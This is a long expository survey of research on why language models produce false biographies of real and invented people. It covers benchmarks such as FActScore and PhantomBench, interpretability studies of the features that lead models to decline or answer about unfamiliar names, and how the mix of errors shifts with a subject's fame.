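A name can influence an invented text in subtle ways. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had several models write German résumés from 30 real job-matching profiles, combining each profile with 40 different names. They told the models to make realistic assumptions where details were missing. Even after the researchers deleted the names and neutralised gendered job titles, a simple classifier could reliably distinguish the résumés written for men from those written for women by small differences in their choice of synonyms. The résumés showed much weaker traces of whether the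 name was German or Turkish.

Most of the words in an invented answer may depend little on the name. In *Probing LLM Hallucination from Within*, Lee, Hsu and colleagues (2024) added random noise to the model's representation of the subject and measured how much the probabilities of the words in the answer changed. Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is closely related to the one Cheang and colleagues used when they blocked names. It is also 0 if nothing changes, but it has no upper limit. It averaged 0.92 for correct answers about real subjects, 1.36 for false answers about them and 0.21 for answers about fictional subjects. The study used only 12 answers of each type, and some of the subjects were not people. The result is compatible with the guesses about nationality, because a name can determine a few words, such as a country, and have almost no effect on the rest of the answer.

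### Questions that assume the subject exists

The question "Where did Brenda Johnston train as a nurse?" presupposes that she exists and is a nurse. A model can treat both assumptions as facts.

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) measured how often models answer questions about things that don't exist. They recombined parts of real names and technical terms into 62,411 new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Delta Air train crash", and kept only those with no exact match in a text collection of 2.3 trillion tokens. Any answer that treated the thing as real counted as a hallucination. They tested 21 models and ran six small, freely downloadable ones on the full set. On average, those six hallucinated 16.2 percent of the time when asked whether the thing existed and 33.4 percent of the time when asked what it meant.

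| Share of false answers (%) | Does it exist? | When? | Where? | What does it mean? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.5 | 76.7 | 83.5 | 86.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.8 | 23.7 | 38.5 | 50.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 13.8 |
| Average of all six models | 16.2 | 22.0 | 28.7 | 33.4 |

Across all four types of question, Gemma 3 gave false answers 73.3 percent of the time and Llama 3.1 only 7.3 percent. Without Gemma 3, the averages would fall to 10.2 percent for existence and 22.8 percent for meaning. That still leaves a gap, but questions that assume something exists don't always lead to more false answers. Llama 3.1 was more likely to confirm that a nonexistent thing was real than to give a date for it.

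Larger and more recent models showed similar variety on smaller subsets. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly confirmed that made-up terms existed 2.8 percent of the time but explained their meaning 35 percent of the time. For made-up events and works, both rates were about 29 percent. Larger models did not always do better, since the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 explained made-up terms about twice as often as the 8-billion-parameter version.

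The false answers often used parts of the invented name. When asked where the "Delta Air train crash" happened, Gemma 3 described a disaster in North Tarrytown, New York, while Mistral 7B described a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport. Jung and Gonen also examined 64 responses in which models declined to answer and found that 11 still contained false information about something related.

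PhantomBench covers technical terms, events, works and places, but not people, whom Jung and Gonen left out of one source to protect privacy. Its relevance to invented biographies depends on whether models treat nonexistent things like obscure real ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and category, abstention rates for nonexistent things correlated at 0.755 with those for rare real things, but only 0.322 with those for common ones. This supports using one as a stand-in for the other when studying whether a model answers, but doesn't show that the answers are equally false. Human raters also judged the made-up events and works to be less specific than rare real ones. Models would probably treat private individuals similarly, but this hasn't been tested.

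Some requests assume much more than that a person exists. Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, gave models the beginning of a numbered list of 25 manga by "Haru Tanemura", an artist who doesn't exist. The request supplied a profession, a body of work and the number of titles. On lists like this one, older models of the Pythia family never abstained. The smaller ones mostly repeated themselves, and made-up entries rose from about 15 percent of answers in models with fewer than a billion parameters to more than 30 percent in larger ones. These models only continue text, and text that announces a list of 25 items is normally followed by all 25.

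### One biography, line by line

In an example from *Physics of Language Models* (2023), a series of papers on how models store facts, we can separate what a model was given from what it added. The researchers asked an early LLaMA model to write a biography of about 50 words for Nicole Kevin Pratt, a fictional person they had created. The request said that she was born in Baltimore on 25 January 1977, studied management at Haverford College, and worked for Procter & Gamble (P&G) in Cincinnati. The biography, which appears in a later part of the series, includes all of this and many other details.

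| Detail in the biography | Likely origin |
|---|---|
| She is American | The request gives an American birthplace, college and workplace |
| She is a woman | Her first name, despite the middle name Kevin |
| She is a business executive | The management degree and the employer in the request |
| She is Vice President of P&G Global Business Services | The title is invented, but the division is real, so it probably comes from what the model learned about the company |
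| P&G hired her as an assistant brand manager in 2000 | A typical first job in marketing, at a plausible age for someone born in 1977 |
| She held leadership positions in brand management, marketing and sales | The first job and the vice presidency, which these positions connect |
| She became Vice President in 2019 | The title that the model had already given her in the opening |
| She lives in Cincinnati with her husband and three children | The city is in the request, and the family is a conventional ending |

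These origins are inferences from comparing the request with the biography, since nobody traced them inside the network. If the request had contained only her name, the model would have had to invent the college and employer too, and the later details would have followed from those.

The last few rows show how a model's own sentences become material for the next ones. If a biography contains details d₁, d₂, …, dₙ in that order, its probability is

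p(d₁ | request) × p(d₂ | request, d₁) × … × p(dₙ | request, d₁, …, dₙ₋₁).

Every factor after the first depends on what the model has already written. Once the model has written that Pratt is a vice president at P&G, a career in brand management becomes likely and a career in nursing very unlikely. This makes an invented life coherent, so its coherence is no evidence that any part of it is true. An early mistake can also shape everything after it. This may be one reason why errors accumulate later in a biography, a pattern measured with a test called FActScore.

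### How much the details vary

Asking again may produce a different life. If a model gives the value v with probability p(v), two independent attempts agree with probability

c = Σ p(v)².

For a birthday spread evenly over the year, the chance c that two answers match is 1/365, or about 0.3 percent. This is consistent with DeepSeek-V3 giving three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. For occupations, agreement can be much higher. If we use the share of engineers among Claude 3.5 Sonnet's male profiles as the probability that a male profile is an engineer, two such profiles would give the same occupation at least 91 percent of the time. For female names, the figure would be between 15 and 21 percent. These profiles were for different names, so the figures only approximate how often two answers about the same person would match.

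A model can repeat a conventional detail across attempts even when it has no information about the person, but it is much less likely to repeat a whole biography. If ten unrelated details each had a 50 percent chance of matching between two attempts, all ten would match in only about one pair of attempts in a thousand. Links between details would make a complete match more common.

Answers from different models can also vary within a narrow range. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots about Kalai's dissertation, the answers placed it at Carnegie Mellon, Harvard and MIT, all famous American universities. Developers can also train models to vary more. *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models* (2024) found that versions of Llama 2 tuned for variety produced a more diverse set of people than the standard version when writing biographies of made-up people. The amount of variation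 therefore depends partly on training, not only on how much a model knows.

### Borrowed lives and true details

Some details in a false biography belong to a real person with a similar name. Saynova and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL connected the made-up people "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy and "Roch Chagnon" with anthropology, probably because of the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer and the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon. It also connected the made-up "Adolphe Trudeau" with Quebec, evidently because of the famous surname. In a full namesake mix-up, such as the one between two Brenda Johnstons, a reader who checks the details will find that they describe a real person.

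A chatbot can also give someone the wrong role in real events. Heise's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* mentions a journalist who had reported on court cases for years and was presented by a chatbot as a criminal. The error came from a real connection between him and crimes, but he had only written about them.

The case of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no significant public profile, is harder to explain. According to Fortune (2025), he asked ChatGPT "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" and read that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to murder a third, and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. None of this had happened, but *AI hallucinations* (2025), by the European privacy organisation noyb, reports that the answer correctly gave the number and sex of his children and his home town. noyb filed a complaint on his behalf with the Norwegian data protection authority in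 March 2025.

Some of the invented details fit patterns in other false biographies. The name suggests Norway, where 21 years is the longest ordinary prison sentence. Private individuals also often enter the news as criminals or victims. Neowin's *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb* reports that noyb searched newspaper archives and other sources and found no real basis for the story, so confusion with a real murderer seems unlikely.

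The true details could have come from the training text or been lucky guesses. Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities, and families with three boys are not rare. Many people look themselves up, and someone would be especially likely to complain if a false story about him happened to match his real family. One published answer isn't enough to decide between these explanations.

ChatGPT stopped giving the story after OpenAI had it search the web for information about people. noyb warned that the false data might remain inside the system, and asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and adjust the model. But if the model put the murder together from general patterns, it may never have stored a record of it that could be deleted. In that case, the model could still invent another story after this one was blocked.

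## Why does a model decline to describe a stranger but answer about a celebrity?

When Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was, it could have replied that it had no information about him, as chatbots often do when asked about strangers. Researchers have traced part of the mechanism behind these replies. It depends heavily on whether the name is familiar to the model, but a model may be familiar with a name and still be unable to recall the fact requested.

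### Declining by default

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarises experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's older and smaller models. The researchers broke the network's activity into features, patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts such as sports or first names. They traced which features strengthened or weakened others as the model produced the first word of a reply. Then they checked the result by turning features up or down and having the model answer again.

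The researchers first asked Haiku about the sport played by Michael Batkin, a name it had no information about. When they gave it the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" to continue, Haiku wrote "Pickleball". When they posed the question as a user talking to an assistant, Haiku apologised and said it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

In the second case, sport-related features still pushed the model towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features pushed it harder towards an apology. Features active in any conversation with a user switch on the "can't answer" features, so the model declines by default. "Unknown name" features add to the effect and also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears.

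The researchers then asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, and Haiku answered "Basketball". Features specific to Jordan activated a group of "known answer" and "known entity" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" features. On this account, the model declines to answer about Batkin because the "can't answer" features are on by default and nothing about his name suppresses them, so it doesn't have to detect that he is a stranger.

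Interventions supported this explanation. When the researchers turned up the known-answer features during the question about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, such as chess. When they turned the same features down during the question about Jordan, it sometimes replied with a word such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of a sport.

The other two questions were about research papers. Haiku was asked to name one by Josh Batson, who helped run these experiments, and replied that it could not confidently do so. None of the known-answer features was active. Increasing their activation made the model give a false answer, and larger increases had a stronger effect.

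When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a much better-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". Three other people wrote that famous deep-learning paper. Karpathy works on deep learning and co-wrote a different paper with "ImageNet" in its title, so the answer is plausible in much the same way as Chicago is for Obama.

Several features that suppressed the default for Jordan were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly. When the researchers substantially weakened these features, the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features became more active, and eventually the model declined. Karpathy's name was apparently familiar enough to switch off the default, although the model didn't name a paper he had written.

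Anthropic describes such misfires as cases in which Claude recognises a name but has no other information about the person. The Karpathy example doesn't quite fit that description, because the model had enough information to choose a paper from his field. It may also have stored one of his real papers and failed to recall it, but the experiment didn't test this.

Contrary to the explanation, turning up the "unknown name" features during the question about Jordan was not enough to make the model decline. The researchers also had to push features far beyond their natural levels to get interesting effects, and they concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Their account rests on a few prompts in one model, so we can't use it to estimate how many plausible errors arise in the same way as the one about Karpathy.

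### Earlier evidence from Gemma and Llama

Similar features had already turned up in other models. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had Google's Gemma 2 models complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest. They then scored each feature on how well it picked out known subjects:

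separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

To find features that pick out unknown subjects, the researchers reversed the subtraction. They wanted features that work for any kind of subject, so they ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four categories and chose those that ranked highest. The best were in the middle layers. In the smaller Gemma model, one feature responded to LeBron James and "Yellow Submarine". Another responded to the made-up player Wilson Brown, the made-up song "Turquoise Submarine" and the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

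The researchers then asked the chatbot version 100 questions about unknown subjects. It declined almost every time when they turned up the unknown-subject feature, and slightly less often than usual when they turned up the known-subject feature. Refusals fell sharply when they altered the model so that it could no longer produce the unknown-subject feature. In one example, the chatbot declined to give details about Wilson Brown, but invented them when the researchers turned up the known-subject feature. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1.

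Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, but the features also affected the chatbot's refusals. Training a model to decline may therefore use a familiarity signal the model already has. Turning up the unknown-subject feature also reduced attention to the name in the parts of the network that extract attributes. An unfamiliar name might therefore make the model both more likely to refuse and less able to recall facts about the person.

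Their definition of "known" allows many plausible errors. A player still counts as known if the model gets the team and position right but the birthplace wrong.

### Detecting a stranger and answering anyway

Some models carry a clear signal that a name is unfamiliar but almost never decline. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four models from the Polish Bielik family on 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. Each prompt asked in Polish who the person was and requested a one-sentence answer. Before the model produced its first word, Brzezinka measured how concentrated the network's activity was. If aᵢ is the activity of neuron i in a layer, one of the measures is

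IPR = Σ pᵢ², where pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σ aⱼ²

This measure is 1 if a single neuron accounts for all the activity and 1/n if n neurons share it equally. Researchers summarise how well such measures work with the AUROC, which here is the probability that a measure ranks a random famous name as more familiar than a random invented one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

For athletes, the better of two such measures scored between 0.95 and 0.98, depending on the model. Results were similar for cities, writers and musicians. Yet in 2,520 answers about athletes, two-thirds of them about obscure or invented athletes, the Bielik models declined twice and hedged once. The request for a one-sentence answer may have made them less likely to decline, but Google's Gemma-4-12B often declined when given the same prompts.

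Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, manipulated the familiarity signal in Gemma-4-12B. Pushing the model's internal state towards "unfamiliar" raised its refusal rate for famous athletes from 24 to 100 percent. Pushing it towards "familiar" cut the rate for obscure and invented athletes from 73 percent to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of them. Equally strong pushes in random directions garbled the text and never produced a refusal.

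The experiment tested the direction on the same athletes used to find it, and applied the push throughout the reply. It therefore shows that this signal can control refusals, but not that Gemma normally relies on it.

In other cases, detecting a fake subject does not lead the model to refuse. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a direction in a model's internal state that perfectly separated fake subjects from real ones. For fake subjects, this direction made words that begin a refusal less likely. When the question was about the capital of "Norlandia", most of the rest of the internal state pushed the model to repeat the start of the name, "Nor". The rest of the state was typically about 12 times as large as the part that detected the fake.

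A broader study of open models also found that signals for declining can lose out. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on answerable and unanswerable questions. They compared the model's scores for possible first words of its reply:

margin = highest score of a word that begins an answer − highest score of a word that begins an abstention

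A positive margin means that the model leans towards answering. The margin's sign matched whether the model answered or declined in 97.6 percent of cases. The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, but it was zero or above for 27 percent of them, ranging from 11 percent in one model to 41 percent in another.

The parts of the network that favoured answering tended to act in earlier layers. The parts that favoured abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the outcome. Multiplying the output of the first group by ten almost eliminated unnecessary abstentions, but multiplying the output of the second group by as much as 1,000 hardly reduced the number of unanswerable questions that the models answered.

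This resembles the failed attempt to make Claude decline to answer questions about Jordan, but the Gemma experiments induced refusals almost every time. The methods differ, since Nguyen and colleagues amplified existing parts of the network instead of adding a chosen direction to its internal state. Their questions also had no definite answer or lacked the necessary context, so the results may not apply to questions about strangers.

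### What a familiarity check lets through

If a model declines mainly because a name is unfamiliar, it will avoid many invented biographies but relatively few errors that fit the person. Getting better at declining could therefore reduce its total errors while increasing the share that fit the person. This is an inference from the mechanism, since none of these studies sorted a model's errors by fit before and after it learned to decline.

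The arithmetic is simple. Let F be the number of fitting errors and I the number of inventions that a model would produce if it always answered. If it declines a fraction f of the questions behind the fitting errors and a fraction i of those behind the inventions, the share of the remaining errors that fit is

F(1 − f) / [F(1 − f) + I(1 − i)]

This share rises whenever i is larger than f. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a model would produce 90 inventions about strangers and 20 fitting errors about celebrities if it never declined, but it declines 80 percent of the questions about strangers and 5 percent of those about celebrities.

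| | Always answers | Declines when the name is unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Inventions about strangers | 90 | 18 |
| Fitting errors about celebrities | 20 | 19 |
| All errors | 110 | 37 |
| Share that fit | 18% | 51% |

The number of errors that fit falls slightly, so people who ask only about celebrities are no worse off. But an error from the second model is much more likely to be one that fits.

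The results for Gemma-4-12B support the assumption that refusal rates differ between famous and unfamiliar people. Brzezinka asked about each athlete five times. Gemma declined all five times for 28 of the 42 obscure athletes and 24 of the 42 invented ones, or 62 percent of the two groups combined, but for only 7 of the 42 famous ones, or 17 percent. If Gemma declined at the same rates on questions it would otherwise get wrong, the odds that a remaining error concerned a famous athlete would rise by a factor of (1 − 0.17)/(1 − 0.62), or about 2.2.

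When Gemma did answer, it was often wrong. An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, accepted all five answers for only 7 of the 42 famous athletes. Even that count may be too high, because in the second study the judge marked about 88 percent of Gemma's explicit refusals as correct. But many of these athletes are famous mainly in Poland. Gemma may have had little information about them, in which case some of its errors would be closer to invention than to errors that fit the person.

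The Bielik models show more clearly the errors that a familiarity check can miss. They often identified famous athletes correctly but added achievements the athletes didn't have, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski. The largest model got all five answers right for 19 of the 42 famous athletes under the strict standard, which also counted some truncated answers as wrong.

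Among the famous athletes, the concentration measures were little help in finding errors. In the largest model, the better of the two had an AUROC of 0.68 for separating athletes with reliably correct answers from the rest, slightly below the 0.70 for a simple measure of uncertainty about the first word. A familiarity check could therefore catch an invented athlete but miss the false title for Lewandowski.

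A stricter check for whether a name is familiar might prevent more plausible errors. The features for familiar names were weaker for Karpathy than for Jordan, so a higher threshold might have made Claude decline to name a paper by Karpathy. But the model would also refuse more questions about moderately well-known people whom it can describe correctly.

This would also require the signal to rise steadily with fame. In the second study, Brzezinka used 1,200 real subjects whose Wikipedia page views varied. The signal's correlation with page views was 0.57 in the largest Bielik model but only 0.09 in Gemma-4-12B.

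Refusals don't depend on familiarity alone. On a subset of these subjects, Gemma declined 52 to 64 percent of the time for real people, depending on their profession, but only 3 percent of the time for cities. Brzezinka interprets this as a separate policy of caution about biographies. Such a policy could also block some plausible errors about celebrities, which would weaken the predicted effect. The answers Gemma did give were still unreliable, and were mostly correct for only 13 of the 149 real subjects it answered about.

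### Judging the fact instead of the name

A model could avoid the unequal effect if it decided whether to decline based on the particular fact, not just the name. It would then describe Karpathy's field but decline to name one of his papers. In *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) looked for a signal that would allow this. They tested Gemma 2 2B on facts about football players, films, cities and songs, and found that for 1,865 of 3,669 subjects it could recall at least one attribute but failed on at least one other.

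They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's internal state as input, on prompts that gave both the subject and the attribute to recall. Before the model answered, the probe predicted whether the model could recall the fact, with an AUROC of about 0.90 in two Gemma models. Ferrando and colleagues had earlier found a single feature in a Gemma chatbot that separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. Their test left out questions that the chatbot declined, so the feature helped identify errors that refusals had not prevented.

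Tamoyan and colleagues labelled a fact as known if most of the relevant tokens of the right answer were among the model's top 500 candidates, and as forgotten if most were in the bottom 30 percent of its vocabulary. A model that ranked Chicago first and Honolulu second for Obama's birthplace would count as knowing the fact, although it would give the wrong answer. The test therefore provides little evidence about errors in which the right answer comes a close second, and the score of 0.90 doesn't mean that a probe would catch 90 percent of plausible errors.

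The probe's accuracy also fell from 82 percent on the original prompts to 65 percent when the prompt began with several statements about the same subject. This could be a problem in biographies, because each new sentence follows others about the same person.

Part of a probe's success can come from the question itself. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, point out that if a model is good at science and bad at history, a probe can predict many errors just by recognising history questions. They estimate the contribution of the model's own knowledge by subtraction:

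model's contribution ≈ accuracy with all information − accuracy with information about the question alone

They found that existing methods rely heavily on information about the question, a shortcut that doesn't transfer well to new kinds of questions. A probe that had learned only that models often get birthdays wrong would flag answers about both Adam Kalai's birthday and Albert Einstein's, although models seldom get Einstein's wrong.

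## How does the mix of errors change with a subject's fame?

If a model declines to answer mainly when a name is unfamiliar, a larger share of its remaining errors should be about well-known people. To check this, researchers have to sort errors by kind and by the subject's fame. Few studies have done both, and most have only counted errors.

### False statements in biographies

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, asked three systems for biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT and ChatGPT had no access to a search engine, while Perplexity AI did. Annotators split each biography into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and looked for support in the English Wikipedia. They needed such a small unit because 40 percent of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. The factual precision of a biography is

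precision = atomic facts that Wikipedia supports / all atomic facts in the biography

A system's score is its average precision over the biographies it wrote, excluding requests it declined. ChatGPT declined 14.2 percent of requests and scored 58.3 percent. InstructGPT almost never declined and scored 42.5 percent. Perplexity AI scored 71.5 percent.

To measure fame, Min and colleagues counted how often Wikipedia mentions each person and how many views the person's article gets, and used the higher number. They drew people evenly from five levels of fame, ranging from counts below 100 to counts of 100,000 or more. ChatGPT's precision fell from 80 percent for the most famous people to 16 percent for the most obscure. Perplexity AI also lost about half of its precision, even with access to search.

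ChatGPT's biographies contained about 35 atomic facts on average. If they were equally long at every level of fame, a biography of a very famous person would contain about 28 supported facts and 7 unsupported ones. A biography of a very obscure person would contain about 6 supported facts and 29 unsupported ones, which is close to a completely invented biography.

However, everyone in the sample has a Wikipedia article, so even the most obscure people have some public record. A private individual such as Arve Hjalmar Holmen would not have qualified. The 16 percent precision applies to obscure public figures, and precision could be even lower for private individuals.

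Wikipedia also leaves out some true facts about obscure people. Min and colleagues searched the web for evidence of 30 unsupported statements ChatGPT made about people in the two lowest levels. They found support for three, including the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere. If a tenth of the unsupported statements about the most obscure people were true, precision would rise from 16 to about 24 percent, still far below 80.

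Very different errors lower precision in the same way. One system correctly wrote that Ylona Garcia had appeared in the television show *ASAP*, then added two programmes that Wikipedia did not support. Both additions are plausible for a television performer. A system asked about John Estes described the actor William Estes instead. A true statement can also lower the score if it only elaborates on an unsupported one, such as the remark that one of Garcia's unsupported programmes is a TV show. Annotators marked such statements as irrelevant, and they made up nearly a quarter of the statements that counted against ChatGPT.

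In all three systems, precision was also much lower towards the end of a biography. Min and colleagues suggest that this is because biographies tend to open with facts that the training text often repeats, such as nationality and profession, and because early mistakes lead to later ones. Both reasons should also apply to celebrities. Their biographies probably begin correctly and go wrong in the less familiar details. Many of the wrong details may still fit the person's profession and period, since the model has already stated those correctly. This is an inference, because the study did not break down the kinds of error by position.

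The link between fame and accuracy also holds for some things other than people. In *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025), GPT-4.1 recommended computer science papers and gave much more accurate details for those with many citations. Above about 1,000 citations, it reproduced the details almost word for word. But *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) found almost no link when models converted medical terms into standard codes, with a correlation of only −0.04 between how common a concept was and how often the models got its code wrong.

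### Associated errors and popularity

Cheang and colleagues come closest to separating the two kinds of error by fame. Their experiment covered parents, spouses and birth dates, and they called an error "associated" if it depended on the person's name. They also divided the people into three groups by monthly Wikipedia page views.

| LLaMA-3-8B's answers | Least popular people | Most popular people |
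|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 52% |
| Associated hallucinations | 1% | 14% |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 94% | 34% |
| Associated share of all errors | about 1% | about 29% |

The last row follows from the others. In the least popular group, 95 of every 100 answers were wrong, and 1 of those errors was associated. In the most popular group, 48 were wrong, and 14 of those errors were associated. The most popular group therefore had roughly half as many errors, but more of them were associated, both in number and as a share of all errors. Mistral-7B showed a similar pattern.

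This contrast is only a tendency, since even for the most popular people, 71 percent of errors (34 of every 48) were unassociated. One likely reason is the choice of questions, since few documents may mention a famous person's mother. Another is that LLaMA-3-8B is a small model. A larger one would probably have stored more of these facts, but this experiment doesn't show which kind of error would have decreased faster.

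The share of errors that are associated hallucinations may not rise steadily with fame. Across all 12,293 questions, 11.4 percent of LLaMA's answers were associated hallucinations. If the three groups were equal in size, the figure for the middle group must have been about 19 percent, which is higher than for the most popular group. Associated hallucinations would then make up about 27 percent of the middle group's errors, almost the same as for the most popular group. On that assumption, the share differs mainly between obscure people and everyone else.

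Fame also did not help identify associated errors. When Cheang and colleagues used page views alone to separate wrong answers from correct ones, they got an AUROC of 0.87 for unassociated errors and 0.48 for associated ones, which is no better than guessing. Distrusting answers about obscure people would therefore catch many inventions, but it would not help distinguish Obama's true birthplace from a false one.

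The mix of errors that people encounter depends on whom they ask about. At LLaMA's error rates, associated errors would make up 24 percent of all errors if 90 percent of questions concerned people in the most popular group and 10 percent concerned people in the least popular group. If the proportions were reversed, associated errors would make up less than 3 percent. Cheang and colleagues similarly argue that associated errors could be a substantial part of the hallucinations users see if users mostly ask about popular subjects.

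LLaMA-3-8B is also a base model, and it completed every sentence in this experiment. Chatbots decline some questions, which changes the mix again. Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to refuse questions on which it had produced unassociated errors and to keep answering those it got right. On new questions, it then refused 82 percent of those that had led to unassociated errors before this training, but only 28 percent of those that had led to associated ones. It also refused 29.5 percent of those it had answered correctly.

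If these refusal rates applied equally at every level of fame, the most popular group would have about 10 associated and 6 unassociated errors left per 100 questions. Associated errors would rise from 29 to 62 percent of that group's errors, but only from 1 to about 4 percent of the least popular group's. Cheang and colleagues did not report refusals by popularity, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the calculation shows how associated errors could be a minority of a base model's errors about the most popular subjects and a majority of a chatbot's.

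### Stable errors about popular subjects

A second study, *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026), sorted errors differently and used larger models. It asked Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash short questions about subjects of known popularity, and sampled five answers to each. An error is "entrenched" if the model keeps giving the same wrong answer and assigns it a high probability. It is a "confabulation", in yet another sense of that word, if the wrong answers vary and each has a low probability. Two further categories cover the remaining combinations.

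Between 53 and 87 percent of the errors about popular subjects were entrenched, depending on the model. For rare subjects, confabulations were the largest category, at 38 to 50 percent of errors. This matches the expectation that plausible errors about famous people are more stable than guesses about unknown ones.

But there were only 45 errors about popular subjects, and not all the subjects were people. A stable error also does not necessarily fit the subject, because a model can repeat a generic guess such as "Portland" every time. The percentages are therefore not comparable with the 29 percent from Cheang and colleagues, although the findings of both studies point in the same direction.

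### Errors about facts the model had stored

Jiang and colleagues found no significant link between the type of error Llama 2 made and how many views the subject's Wikipedia page had received in the past year. They hand-sorted 200 of its errors, all on facts it got right when the question was worded differently, into wrong names, expressions of uncertainty, and irrelevant replies. Wrong names made up between 52 and 55 percent of the errors at each of four levels of popularity.

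These types do not separate inventions from errors that fit. "Chicago" and "Portland" would both count as wrong names, so the share of inventions could change a great deal without affecting the totals. Jiang and colleagues also chose facts that the model had stored, which left out the people it had no information about, for whom inventions should be most common. With only about 50 errors at each level, they could easily have missed a difference of less than 20 percentage points.

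Their result is more informative about recall. When a model has stored a fact but fails to produce it, the subject's fame seems to have little influence on whether the model names something else, hedges or changes the subject. Fame may still affect how often recall fails. Jiang and colleagues found that Llama 2 had a weak tendency to make more mistakes about less popular subjects, and Calderon and colleagues found a much clearer tendency in Gemini-3-Pro.

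The fame of the wrong answer could matter as well as the fame of the subject. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) had models choose between two scientists, and scored the scientists' fame by combining the length of their Wikipedia pages, page views and external links. The models made errors less often when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, so a general tendency to pick famous names when unsure cannot explain these errors. Perhaps the models had stored enough about the famous scientist to rule that answer out. Because the test offered only two names, it shows little about which wrong names a model would produce without being given any.

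### Longer biographies, more false statements

A model that has learned more about a celebrity can write more about them, which creates more opportunities for error. Ivgi and colleagues had Pythia models of different sizes write biographies of 25 people at each of five levels of popularity, and used ChatGPT to check the statements against Wikipedia. At every level, including the most popular, larger models made more true statements and more false ones.

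The smallest models made fewer countable errors partly because Ivgi and colleagues counted a statement as true or false only the first time it appeared, and these models tend to repeat themselves.

Ivgi and colleagues also say that the rate of false statements rises with model size. But Min and colleagues found that larger versions of Alpaca and Vicuna, two model families further trained to follow instructions, were more precise. The Pythia models had no such training, which may explain some of the difference. Chance may also explain some of it, since there were 25 people at each level.

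A more precise biography can still contain more errors if it is longer. A biography of 10 statements with a precision of 50 percent contains 5 false ones, while one of 30 statements with a precision of 70 percent contains 9. Length also mattered when Min and colleagues ran an automated version of their test on 500 more people. GPT-4 was about as precise as ChatGPT but wrote 61 atomic facts per biography, compared with ChatGPT's 37, so each of its biographies contained roughly 1.6 times as many unsupported statements, scattered among many more correct ones.

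### Error rates in newer models

Newer models make far fewer errors about people, but the published rates rarely show which errors remain. OpenAI has tested several models on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. In February 2025, GPT-4.5 answered 78 percent of the questions correctly and 19 percent incorrectly, according to figures that Puneet Anand collected for the company AIMon from OpenAI's documentation. Two months later, the smaller o4-mini got 36 percent right and 48 percent wrong.

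If the remaining answers were refusals, GPT-4.5 gave a wrong answer to 86 percent of the questions it did not get right, and o4-mini to 75 percent. In that case, GPT-4.5 made fewer errors because it answered more questions correctly, even though it refused slightly less often when it did not get the answer right. The totals do not separate famous people from less famous ones, or plausible errors from implausible ones.

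Charts that accompany OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) give hallucination rates on the biography test that Min and colleagues designed. Without web access, the reasoning version of GPT-5 had a rate of 3.7 percent, while the worst of the seven models compared had a rate of 37.7 percent. With web access, the rates for five models ranged from 1.0 to 5.7 percent.

An error rate as low as 3.7 percent is compatible with very different mixes of errors. Suppose a model writes 100 biographies of 35 statements each, and about 130 of the 3,500 statements are false. Every biography could have one or two wrong details, or four could be almost entirely invented while the other 96 contain no errors. We would need the error rate for each biography, not only the average, to distinguish these cases.

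*Beyond Questions* splits its results by popularity and covers more recent models, which the researchers tested in September and October 2026. They asked each model to state everything it could about a subject. DeepSeek V3.2's precision rose with popularity, from 37 to 43 to 48 percent, while Llama 4 Scout's hardly changed. GPT-5.4 was less precise about popular subjects than about obscure ones.

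All of these differences are small compared with ChatGPT's fall from 80 to 16 percent in 2023. One reason may be that the open-ended request did not specify which facts to state, so models could write less about subjects they had little information on. Another is that the least popular subjects were not very obscure, since each had a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters. The subjects also included places, organisations and works of art, so the comparison with biographies is less direct.

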